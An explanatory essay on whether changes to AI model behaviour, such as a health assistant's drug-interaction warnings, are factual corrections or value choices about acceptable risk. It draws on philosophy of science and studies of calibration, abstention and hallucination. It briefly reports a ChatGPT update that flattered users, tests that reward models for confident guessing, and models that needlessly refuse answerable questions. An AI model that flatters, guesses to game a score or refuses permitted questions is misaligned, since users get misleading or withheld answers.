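# Separating epistemic corrections from value choices when humans adjust AI behavior

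## How people change an AI model, and two ways to describe a change

Companies that run AI models frequently change how the models behave, and they often describe a change as fixing an error. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s over whether anyone can correct errors without also deciding which errors matter most. Their debate was about scientists and hypotheses, but much of it also applies to people who change what a model tells its users.

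An *overseer* is anyone who can change a model's behavior, such as a developer, a company that builds the model into a product, or a regulator. An *adjustment* is any deliberate change to that behavior through training, written instructions or filters. An adjustment is an *epistemic correction* if its whole justification is evidence about what is true or likely. It is a *value choice* if its justification depends on what is good, fair, harmful or worth risking.

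### Where overseers can change a model

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token given the text so far, and picks one of the likely ones. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, developers run the program over a very large body of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The model learns facts from the text instead of having them entered by hand. For example, a model may connect warfarin, a blood thinner, with bleeding because many of its training texts do.

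The choice of training texts is therefore the earliest point of control. For a related model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mixed public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then cleaned and filtered the mix using several methods. A developer who removes a website of folk remedies from such a mix has adjusted the model before anyone uses it.

*Post-training* turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a ChatGPT update went wrong, explains the process in plain terms. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scores are based on human judgments.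 Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* explains that human raters rank alternative answers, typically by how helpful, harmless and honest they find them, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings and score new answers in the raters' place. When OpenAI designs the reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules, and whether users like them. Someone has to decide how much correctness counts relative to the other criteria.

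People also control a model's behavior through written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. In one method that Dung describes, a model uses a list of principles to criticize and revise its own draft answers, and developers train on the revisions. OpenAI staff also write tests to see where a model departs from the Model Spec.

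Two other methods leave the weights unchanged. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer or deploying company places before every conversation. Overseers can rewrite it in minutes. A *filter* is a separate program that checks requests or answers and intervenes when it detects something its makers want to block. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Fable 5 scored about as well as the stronger Mythos 5, except on topics that triggered its safety filters, where it scored like the older Opus 4.8.

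Developers finally run tests to decide whether to release a change. OpenAI's failed update of April 2025 shows how much these tests matter. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and the new version of the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. Before launch, the model had done well on the standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Within days it patched the system prompt and then restored the earlier version. Adding the signal and trusting the trial users over the expert testers were both choices about what should count as a good answer.

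### A health assistant and two medicines

Suppose a company runs a health assistant, and patients ask it whether they can take two medicines together. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and AI models can give wrong answers. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the September 2025 version of GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to list only serious interactions. They compared its output with UpToDate, an interaction checker for clinicians. Of the model's 726 warnings, 349 concerned pairs for which UpToDate lists no interaction, and another 262 concerned pairs for which it recommends no more than monitoring. The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate classes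 as major. UpToDate can be wrong too, so these disagreements are not necessarily the model's errors. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

An AI system's errors can be mostly false alarms or mostly missed problems. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), clinicians checked a system's reviews of 277 patients' medicines. The system had flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action, along with 12 of the 71 who did not. The first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health tool, found the opposite pattern. Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* that the tool failed to direct users to medical attention in more than half of the emergency cases.

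The imaginary assistant's overseers test it on 1,000 pairs of medicines, of which 100 are dangerous together. It calls 20 of the dangerous pairs safe and warns against 50 of the harmless ones. The overseers retrain it on answers that pharmacists have corrected, raise the reward for catching an interaction, and add a line to the system prompt telling it to warn when in doubt. On the next test, the assistant calls 5 dangerous pairs safe and warns against 140 harmless ones.

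The company announces that it has fixed errors in the assistant's answers about drug interactions. The announcement is accurate as far as it goes. The assistant used to call fifteen dangerous pairs of drugs safe, and it now gets them right. Anyone can look up the evidence that these pairs are dangerous.

But the total number of wrong answers has risen from 70 to 145, because the overseers have exchanged 15 missed interactions for 90 needless warnings. If only the harm of the mistakes counts, the exchange is good only if a missed interaction is, on average, more than six times as bad as a needless warning. Pharmacologists can estimate how often each mistake injures someone, but they cannot determine from their data how many frightened or undertreated patients one avoided hemorrhage is worth. On this description, the overseers decided how much risk and what kind of risk patients should bear.

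Needless warnings can also harm people. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, cites a clinical finding that when patients on a common class of blood thinner interrupt the treatment themselves, clotting events rise from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years. He also cites evidence that clinicians override more than 90 percent of their software's interaction alerts. This suggests that too many warnings can teach people to ignore the ones that matter, though comparable evidence about patients is missing. Whether a combination of medicines counts as harmless also depends on a cut-off. In one part of *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of test cases for medication warnings, a patient's medicines count as safe only if no interaction between them rates above "Minor".

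Someone who prefers the company's description could fairly reply that the adjustment had separate parts. The pharmacists' corrections alone might have reduced both kinds of mistake, and perhaps only the higher reward and the line in the system prompt reduced one kind while increasing the other. On that view, the company made an epistemic correction and a value choice on the same day and announced them under one name.

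Real developers also switch between the two descriptions. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) lists as a limitation that MIND, a question-answering model for psychiatry, generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. The paper first treats this as a defect and suggests more training data as the remedy. It then treats the same behavior as a policy, calling it appropriate because the answers depend heavily on context and the developers designed MIND "to be conservative and safe".

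Overseers also cannot assume that an assistant with fewer factual errors gives less risky advice. Doshi had six small models answer real patients' questions and scored 300 of the answers separately for factual error and for risky wording, such as dosing instructions or unhedged reassurance. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1. This figure is rough because other language models did the risk scoring, and they agreed poorly with one another in the categories that call for clinical judgment. The scoring rules also include a judgment about harm, since they treat a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary trip to the emergency room.

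### Values and the risk of error

*Epistemic values* are standards that serve truth and knowledge. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, traces the usual list to Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the marks of a good theory. *Non-epistemic values* are ethical, political, commercial and other practical values. For the health assistant, they include patients' safety, patients' freedom to decide for themselves, and the company's wish to avoid lawsuits. Some philosophers doubt that the two kinds can be sharply separated, because scientists have to interpret and weigh even accuracy and simplicity, and their other commitments may influence how they do this. Douglas shares this doubt but keeps the distinction as a reminder of which goals a value mainly serves in a given setting.

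The *value-free ideal* is the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in justifying a factual finding. It still allows values to influence other parts of research. A researcher may study cancer because she wants to save lives, and ethics may forbid certain experiments, but under the ideal her wish to save lives should not count when she judges whether a drug works. When people adjust a model, an epistemic correction is the counterpart of a factual finding.

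The main challenge to the ideal starts from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) credits the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who in 1965 sorted the results of any such decision into four outcomes. For example, the claim might be that two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant would accept it by telling the patient so.

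| Hempel's outcome | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|
| Accepted and true | She takes both medicines and comes to no harm |
| Rejected and false | She avoids a dangerous combination |
| Accepted but false | She takes a dangerous combination |
| Rejected but true | She forgoes a medicine she could have taken, or sees a doctor for nothing |

Hempel held that value judgments have no bearing on whether a claim is true. The fact that a patient would suffer from a drug interaction, for example, is no evidence that the interaction exists. But he thought a rule for when to accept a claim has no clear meaning until someone has assigned values to the four outcomes. These values need not be ethical. For a claim that leads to no practical action, he based them on the goals of science, such as reliable and systematic knowledge. Practical consequences also count when people act on the claim, as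 when a patient reaches for the second pill box.

The assignment is hard to avoid because, as Douglas points out, a given test can produce fewer false alarms only by producing more misses, and vice versa. Better evidence can reduce both, but some uncertainty remains, so scientists still have to balance the two kinds of error. Richard Rudner had concluded in 1953 that scientists must therefore make ethical judgments when they decide how strong the evidence has to be. Douglas extended the point to earlier stages of research, using cancer studies of the pollutant dioxin as her case.

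*An Introduction to Values and Science* (Elliott and Richards) reports that most philosophers who work on the subject now reject the value-free ideal, though it lists a good number of recent attempts to rescue it. One of these, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025), argues that science has its own non-arbitrary standards for how much evidence is enough, and that bringing in social values would weaken its conclusions. If this is right, the overseers of a health assistant might hope for a similar professional standard for when to warn, one that does not depend on anyone's view of what patients ought to risk.

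### Why the label matters

Calling an adjustment a correction affects who gets to question it. A neutral fix seems to require only that the overseers get the pharmacology right. A qualified pharmacist can check that, and there is no more reason to consult patients than there would be over a misprint in a dosage table. But if the overseers decided that one missed drug interaction is worse than six needless warnings, patients can reasonably ask who decided this, by what right, and why nobody told them.

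Companies' own statements are mixed. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it later promised to announce even subtle changes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public specification helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature", which assumes that the two can be told apart. But it also describes what counts as "helpful and safe" as "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making".

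OpenAI's health work shows how closely factual corrections and value choices can be linked. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians have given feedback on model answers over 600,000 times, and the company credits them with shaping, among other things, "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". A physician knows better than most people how likely a symptom is to be serious. But how hard to press a worried person to see a doctor also depends on how bad a wasted visit or a missed illness would be for that person, and a single rating combines both judgments. It remains an open question whether the overseers of a health assistant could correct its medicine and leave that weighing to someone else, or whether every corrected answer already includes it.

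## How sure a model must be before it answers

Someone has to decide how probable it must be that a patient can safely take two medicines together before a health assistant tells her so. An *acceptance threshold* is the probability that a claim must exceed before a model asserts it or a person acts on it. Rudner argued that scientists cannot set such a threshold without a value judgment, and his argument applies to models with few changes.

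### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began with three arguments that he thought too weak: that the decision to have science at all involves a value judgment, that scientists choose their problems according to what they value, and that scientists are human and cannot keep their preferences out of their work. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choices made before the research begins are not part of its method, and that bias is a fault scientists should reduce. The same reply works for AI. A company that builds a health assistant instead of a tax assistant shows what it values, and a pharmacist who corrects the assistant's answers may dislike herbal remedies, but neither fact shows that a careful correction needs a value judgment.

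Rudner's own argument is that scientists make value judgments as part of the scientific method, and not only as parents or citizens. Their work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".

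Rudner illustrated the last premise with two cases from industrial quality control. People would demand high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill. They would demand less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Suppose an inspector has sampled both products and is 97 percent confident in each claim. She could reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug, although her evidence is equally good for both. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them in those terms.

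Rudner used statistics to make the point more exact. Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher picks a significance level, which sets how often she is willing to reject a hypothesis that is true. At the 5 percent level, she accepts that mistake one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook that lists 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.3 percent as the usual levels and adds that there is "nothing sacred" about them. He also quoted a textbook by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which describes the choice of which error is more important to avoid as "a subjective matter."

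Rudner offered a "rational reconstruction" of scientific method, an account of the steps the method must contain if it is to justify its results. He left the question of what scientists actually think about as they work to empirical research. A researcher may use the 5 percent level out of habit, without thinking about consequences, but that level still makes sense only under some rough assumption about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. An overseer therefore cannot rebut the argument by reporting that nobody at the company discussed harm when they tuned the assistant. Rudner thought that people who make such judgments without noticing should start to make them openly.

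### From stakes to a number

The paper contains no formula, but a short calculation supplies one. Suppose that a right answer is worth B to the person who asked, that a wrong answer costs her C, and that "I don't know" is worth 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then answering is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)C.

Answering is better than declining when this amount is greater than 0, which happens when

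p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of C to B. The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, 0.9 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. Rudner's toxic drug has a large C, and his belt buckles have a small one. Anyone who sets a threshold of t is therefore treating a wrong answer as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a right answer is good, whether or not they realize it.

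Declining to answer can also do harm. A patient who cannot reach a pharmacist on a Sunday may be harmed if she stops taking her blood thinner because the assistant would not answer. If declining does harm A, the threshold for answering falls to (C − A)/(B + C). With B at 1 and C at 9, the threshold is 0.9 when declining does no harm and 0.6 when the harm is 3. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the training penalty for declining questions the model could have answered. With no such penalty, the model became much more cautious. It did best on unanswerable questions, but it needlessly refused many answerable ones, and its accuracy on those dropped sharply. Adding a penalty led the model to answer such questions again.

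The two ways of being wrong about a drug interaction also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the assistant must either clear a pair of medicines or warn against it, and a missed interaction is six times as bad as a needless warning (the break-even ratio in the imaginary company's retraining). Warning is then the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/7, or about 14 percent, so the assistant should warn against many pairs that are probably harmless.

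### One hundred answers

Thresholds are only useful if a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims at that confidence are true. This match is called *calibration*. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them.

Suppose the health assistant is calibrated and has drafted answers to 100 questions about medicines. It gives 40 of them a 0.995 probability of being right, 30 a probability of 0.92, 20 a probability of 0.70, and 10 a probability of 0.40. The overseers only have to decide which drafts patients will see. The table shows the expected results for four thresholds, and the total value of the answers if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, −9 or −99.

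| Threshold | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Value if it costs 9 | Value if it costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85.4 | 14.6 | 70.8 | −46.0 | −1,360.0 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 81.4 | 8.6 | **72.8** | 4.0 | −770.0 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 67.4 | 2.6 | 64.8 | **44.0** | −190.0 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 39.8 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 38.0 | **20.0** |

The assistant has the same information in every row. When the overseers raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, patients get 6 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. Raising it again to 0.99 removes another 2.4 wrong answers and another 27.6 right ones. A pharmacist who knew everything about the medicines could agree with every number in the first four columns and still have no reason to prefer one row. Research can help to estimate C by measuring how often a wrong answer leads to an injury, but it can't determine how many useful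 answers people should give up to prevent one injury.

The overseers do not need an exact figure, however. In this example, 0.9 is the best of the four thresholds for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is between about 2.3 and 11.5 times as bad as a right answer is good, so people whose values differ moderately could agree on it. The threshold would still be a value choice, and someone who thought a wrong answer was 50 times as bad would have grounds to object.

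### Tests that reward guessing

AI researchers have arrived at the same formula by asking why models confidently state plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, and many appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper's mathematics implies that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

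The other part is the tests developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance. Such a test sets C to 0 in the formula, so the threshold is 0 and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting ignorance, but its scoring guide may rank such an answer below a fair one that contains made-up facts. Because developers choose models and training methods by their scores on these tests, they have an incentive to build models that guess.

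As a remedy, the researchers propose that every test question state a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With B = 1 and C = t/(1 − t), the expression C/(B + C) reduces to t, so a model gains by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with a penalty of 3, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for 0.75, which is a slip.)

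The mathematics does not determine the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues write that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". That is reasonable for a test, which can use several thresholds and check whether a model follows each one. But a company releasing a health assistant has to choose a threshold for actual patients, and a random one would be hard to defend to them.

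Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call the true value of a response "context specific and subjective" in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They also point out that OpenAI's Model Spec only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking implies that C is greater than 0, but it is compatible with a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.99.

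Which of two models scores higher can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined almost none. A smaller version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but the newer one scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4 percent of the credit for a right one.

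Kalai and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested a simple way to reduce false answers. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. They tested four leading models on 4,326 questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent and right answers from 71 to 61 percent. Accuracy fell for all four models, but their scores rose when each wrong answer lost a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the researchers included the scoring rule in the question, the method improved the score at every penalty they tried. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models barely decline more often as the stated penalty rises.

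Some testers now routinely penalize wrong answers. The company Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize refusals. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, The Decoder reported that the model had given a false answer to 88 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56 percent accuracy and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55 percent. But the successor had a net score of 33, compared with 16 for the older model, which means that it gave roughly 22 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 40 and declined to answer far more often.

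The ranking on a test of this kind still depends on how heavily the test penalizes wrong answers. The testers subtract one point for each wrong answer, which sets the harm of a wrong answer (C) equal to the benefit of a right one (B). On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 against Fable's 46. The published figures imply that Fable gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and Carbon about 5, while Carbon gives about 9 fewer right ones. Fable is therefore the better model for these questions if C is less than about half of B, and Carbon is better if C is higher.

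Developers can also build a penalty for wrong answers into a model's training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers rewarded models with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. Different values of λ produced models with different attitudes to risk on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. The researchers advise developers to choose λ by looking at how often the resulting model is wrong, how often it declines, and how much reward it would earn in use. A developer who does this can see what each λ would lead to, but still has to decide which result she wants.

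### Whether a default would be neutral

An overseer who uses the simplest default, which is to train for accuracy and penalize nothing, is still making a choice. The assistant in the example would answer all 100 questions, including the ten on which it is more likely wrong than right. Under this default, false reassurance about a dangerous combination counts as no worse than "I don't know". Few patients would agree, and a company defending the default would need to explain why they should.

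A threshold of 0.5, which means asserting whatever is more likely true than false, has a better claim to neutrality because it gives equal weight to gaining a truth and avoiding a falsehood. Hempel left room for a purely epistemic choice of this kind. But people who care only about truth can still weigh the two differently. The editor of a reference book may prefer ten gaps to one false entry, and the editor of a list of promising leads may prefer the reverse. People will also act on the assistant's answers, so the choice of threshold has practical consequences. Kalai and colleagues call a threshold of 0.5 "not uniformly appropriate", although arguably better than the threshold of 0 that most tests now imply.

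A fixed threshold is predictable, and it stops people from changing the standard when they dislike a result, which is one reason Uygun Tunç and Tunç want science to keep its own standards of evidence. These are good reasons to have a default, but they don't make its level neutral. If a company used 0.95 everywhere because the number sounds scientific, it would be treating a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, whether the question was about warfarin or cough drops.

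### Norton's objection

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (2021), the philosopher John Norton objects that Rudner proved much less than the title of his paper implies, because hypotheses with grave human consequences are rare in science. When Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, he could not have foreseen nuclear weapons, so he could not have raised his standard of evidence on their account. Most scientists rarely make ethical judgments, unlike judges, who make them every working day.

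Norton's more serious complaint is that Rudner used the word "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports how the evidence bears on a hypothesis, whatever that means for society. In the broad sense, a scientist also hires staff, disposes of waste and gives advice. Accepting that a drug is free of a contaminant, he argues, has no human significance by itself. It becomes significant when the scientist decides whether to endorse the procedure in a manual for making the drug, and she makes that ethical judgment as a member of society, not as a scientist.

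The point about rarity applies to much of what people ask a model. If someone asks about an electron's spin, a wrong answer does little harm, so almost any sensible threshold will do. But unlike Bohr, overseers set a policy in advance for millions of questions, and the overseers of a health assistant know that some of its answers could injure people.

The point about two senses is harder to assess. Norton says that the narrow scientist accepts hypotheses, such as that electrons have spin one-half. The evidence for that hypothesis would pass any reasonable threshold. In a closer case, one could still ask her how probable a hypothesis must be before she accepts it, and Norton does not say how she should answer. She could refuse to accept anything and report only the strength of the evidence, which is Richard Jeffrey's position. Rudner had already argued against this kind of view, on the grounds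 that stating a probability means accepting a claim.

This dispute matters less for the health assistant, because when it tells a patient that she can take both medicines, it gives advice, just as Norton's drug manual does. If Norton is right, the assistant's overseers choose the threshold as members of society and not as experts on medicines, but their choice is still ethical. On his view, the estimate of p, or how strongly the evidence supports a claim about two medicines, does not depend on what anyone values. An adjustment that improved only these estimates could then be an epistemic correction.

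### Knowing more and demanding more

An adjustment can improve results at every threshold. Suppose the overseers connect the assistant to a reliable database that settles the 20 questions on which its answers had a probability of 0.70, so that it now answers all of them correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the expected results improve from 81.4 right and 8.6 wrong to 87.4 right and 2.6 wrong. At 0.9 and 0.99, patients get 20 more right answers and no more wrong ones. Someone who would subtract 1 for a wrong answer and someone who would subtract 99 can both welcome the change, because neither has to give anything up.

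Raising the threshold never has this effect. It removes some wrong answers and some right ones with them. Either kind of change may reduce the assistant's false statements, so counting its right answers as well helps tell the two apart.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, kept the thresholds fixed and improved the estimates. They left the answers of a small open model unchanged and trained a separate component to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold, 0.65 in one set of runs and 0.85 in another. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the new component raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Per 100 questions,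 that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 wrong ones in both cases. Because the model's answers were the same, the gain came from better estimates of which ones were right.

The gain only partly carried over to a second set of questions. The component still did better on average than the original filter, but a system that declined every question would have scored higher than either. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the probabilities on the trivia questions, and on the new ones only 57 percent of the displayed answers were right, well below both thresholds. A threshold of 0.85 doesn't protect users if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, and their accuracy is a factual question that overseers can check.

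Other work suggests that models often have usable information about whether a question is answerable, yet answer when they should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, call this "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". They studied ten small models on questions that included many without a definite answer. Just before a model begins to write, its internal signals distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but on average they favored answering for 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. The researchers traced this to a small set of components. Those that push toward answering act early, and those that push toward declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. A simple program that read these components chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often and reduced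 needless refusals by a factor of 2.5.

Models will still need thresholds even if their estimates improve. As Kalai and colleagues observe, some questions will stay unanswerable even for a model that can search the web. A patient, for example, may leave out the one fact on which the answer depends. But overseers can report epistemic corrections separately from value choices. The imaginary company could have reported its pharmacists' corrections separately from its instruction to warn when in doubt.

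## Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Of the changes an overseer can make to a model, correcting its probabilities has the best claim to being purely epistemic. Suppose a health assistant gives two medicines a 30 percent chance of interacting dangerously when the evidence supports 5 percent. The overseer can lower the figure without deciding how much risk a patient should take. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting it, and let other people decide what to do.

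### One vaccine for monkeys and children

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts or rejects hypotheses has to weigh the consequences of mistakes. He concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject them. In his example, a manufacturer tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus, which makes it probable to some degree that the whole batch is free of active virus. The scientist can't tell from this what the vaccine will be used for. A physician may want to give it to children, or a veterinarian to pet monkeys, and a probability that is high enough for the monkeys could be too low for the children.

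Suppose the probability is 0.99, the veterinarian would act at 0.95, and the physician would act only at 0.9999. Accepting the claim would mislead the physician, and rejecting it would deprive the veterinarian of a usable vaccine. The strictest standard anyone might need is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey thought the problem was worse for scientific laws, because people apply them in many different decisions. He concluded that the scientist could either give everyone the same probability or make a separate decision for each use.

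A health assistant has a similarly mixed audience. A pharmacist checking a prescription, a student and a patient with a history of bleeding may all ask about the same two medicines, and no single "yes" or "no" suits all three. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* warns that decisions can be skewed if scientists and policy makers both allow for social consequences, which is another reason to report the plain probability. For example, a doctor who warns patients once a risk reaches one in seven (about 14 percent) would not warn them about a 5 percent risk. But if the assistant has cautiously raised the figure to 20 percent, she will give a warning that her own standard doesn't call for.

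### Whether stating a probability means accepting it

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. She must have decided that the evidence for this second hypothesis was strong enough, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. Douglas objects that Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress, in which the scientist has to assign a probability to her probability, then a probability to that one, and so on.

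The philosopher Tobias Henschen replies that the chain is short in practice. He imagines a study in which 100 rats receive dioxin and 100 do not, and pathologists find cancer in 25 of the exposed rats and 15 of the others. If dioxin were harmless, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time. To turn this into a probability that dioxin is harmless, the researchers also need a starting probability. They can then estimate the probability that their statistical assumptions hold and the probability that the pathologists read the slides correctly. Henschen argues that after this they have nothing further to estimate and do not need to accept anything.

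This answers the charge of an infinite regress, but it does not show that researchers reach the last estimate without weighing consequences. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue against the view that reporting probabilities removes the problem. An analyst might be wrong in indefinitely many ways, and she still chooses how many to consider and how precise a figure to state. Each choice has benefits and drawbacks for the people who use her result.

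In one respect, a language model fits Jeffrey's picture better than a scientist does, because it computes probabilities without accepting anything. But its overseers have to accept a claim about those probabilities before they offer them to patients. Suppose they want to check that the model is calibrated when it reports a 5 percent risk. By the usual statistical formula, they need about 1,800 test cases to estimate the actual rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, and about 7,300 to estimate it to within half a point. They cannot decide from statistics alone whether the extra precision is worth 5,500 more cases.

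Jeffrey acknowledged weaknesses in his position. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for such a theory. Even if scientists had one, they would find it hard to apply. His account also looks nothing like ordinary science, since a physics textbook lists Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. He conceded that these problems might defeat his proposal, but he denied that they could save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

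Hatchwell (2024) renews the defense in *Individual values and inductive risk*, arguing that a Bayesian model, in which a rational person holds beliefs in degrees and revises them as evidence arrives, is a suitable alternative to how scientists now treat belief. She also sees a tension between principles of science ethics and letting values into science through inductive risk. Hicks and colleagues doubt that the model describes real people, whose degrees of belief are often indefinite and need not obey the rules of probability. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reviews many recent defenses of the value-free ideal and concludes that they generally fail, though he grants that defenders keep appearing.

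### Believing without acting

Isaac Levi, answering Rudner in the early 1960s, agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but he distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Someone acting on a claim has to consider what would happen if it were false, while an inquirer who wants only to know the truth can treat every false belief as an equally serious mistake, whatever its practical effects. She can also suspend judgment, which Levi did not count as a mistake. He thought the amount of evidence she demands then reflects her caution as an inquirer, not an ethical judgment.

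Levi and Jeffrey therefore cannot both be right about what scientists do. Henschen does not choose between them, and argues only that Rudner's supporters have refuted neither. His main illustration of Levi's view is the discovery of the Higgs boson, announced in 2012. Physicists required a signal so strong that background events alone would produce one like it about once in 3.5 million cases. Some of their reasons were technical. They were searching in many places at once, which made a chance signal somewhere more likely, and their models of the background might have been slightly wrong. A false discovery would also have misdirected later research. Henschen calls such considerations pragmatic but denies that they involve any particular group's interests.

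Henschen extends this to research with practical consequences. A truth-seeking scientist studying dioxin would start from the hypothesis that it does not cause cancer, demand strong evidence before rejecting it, and count most borderline tissue samples as non-cancerous. If the evidence fell short, she would suspend judgment and leave regulation to the authorities. Critics could object that this policy favors the chemical industry. Henschen replies that suspending judgment does not mean declaring dioxin safe, and that the same caution works against industry when a company has to show that its drug is beneficial.

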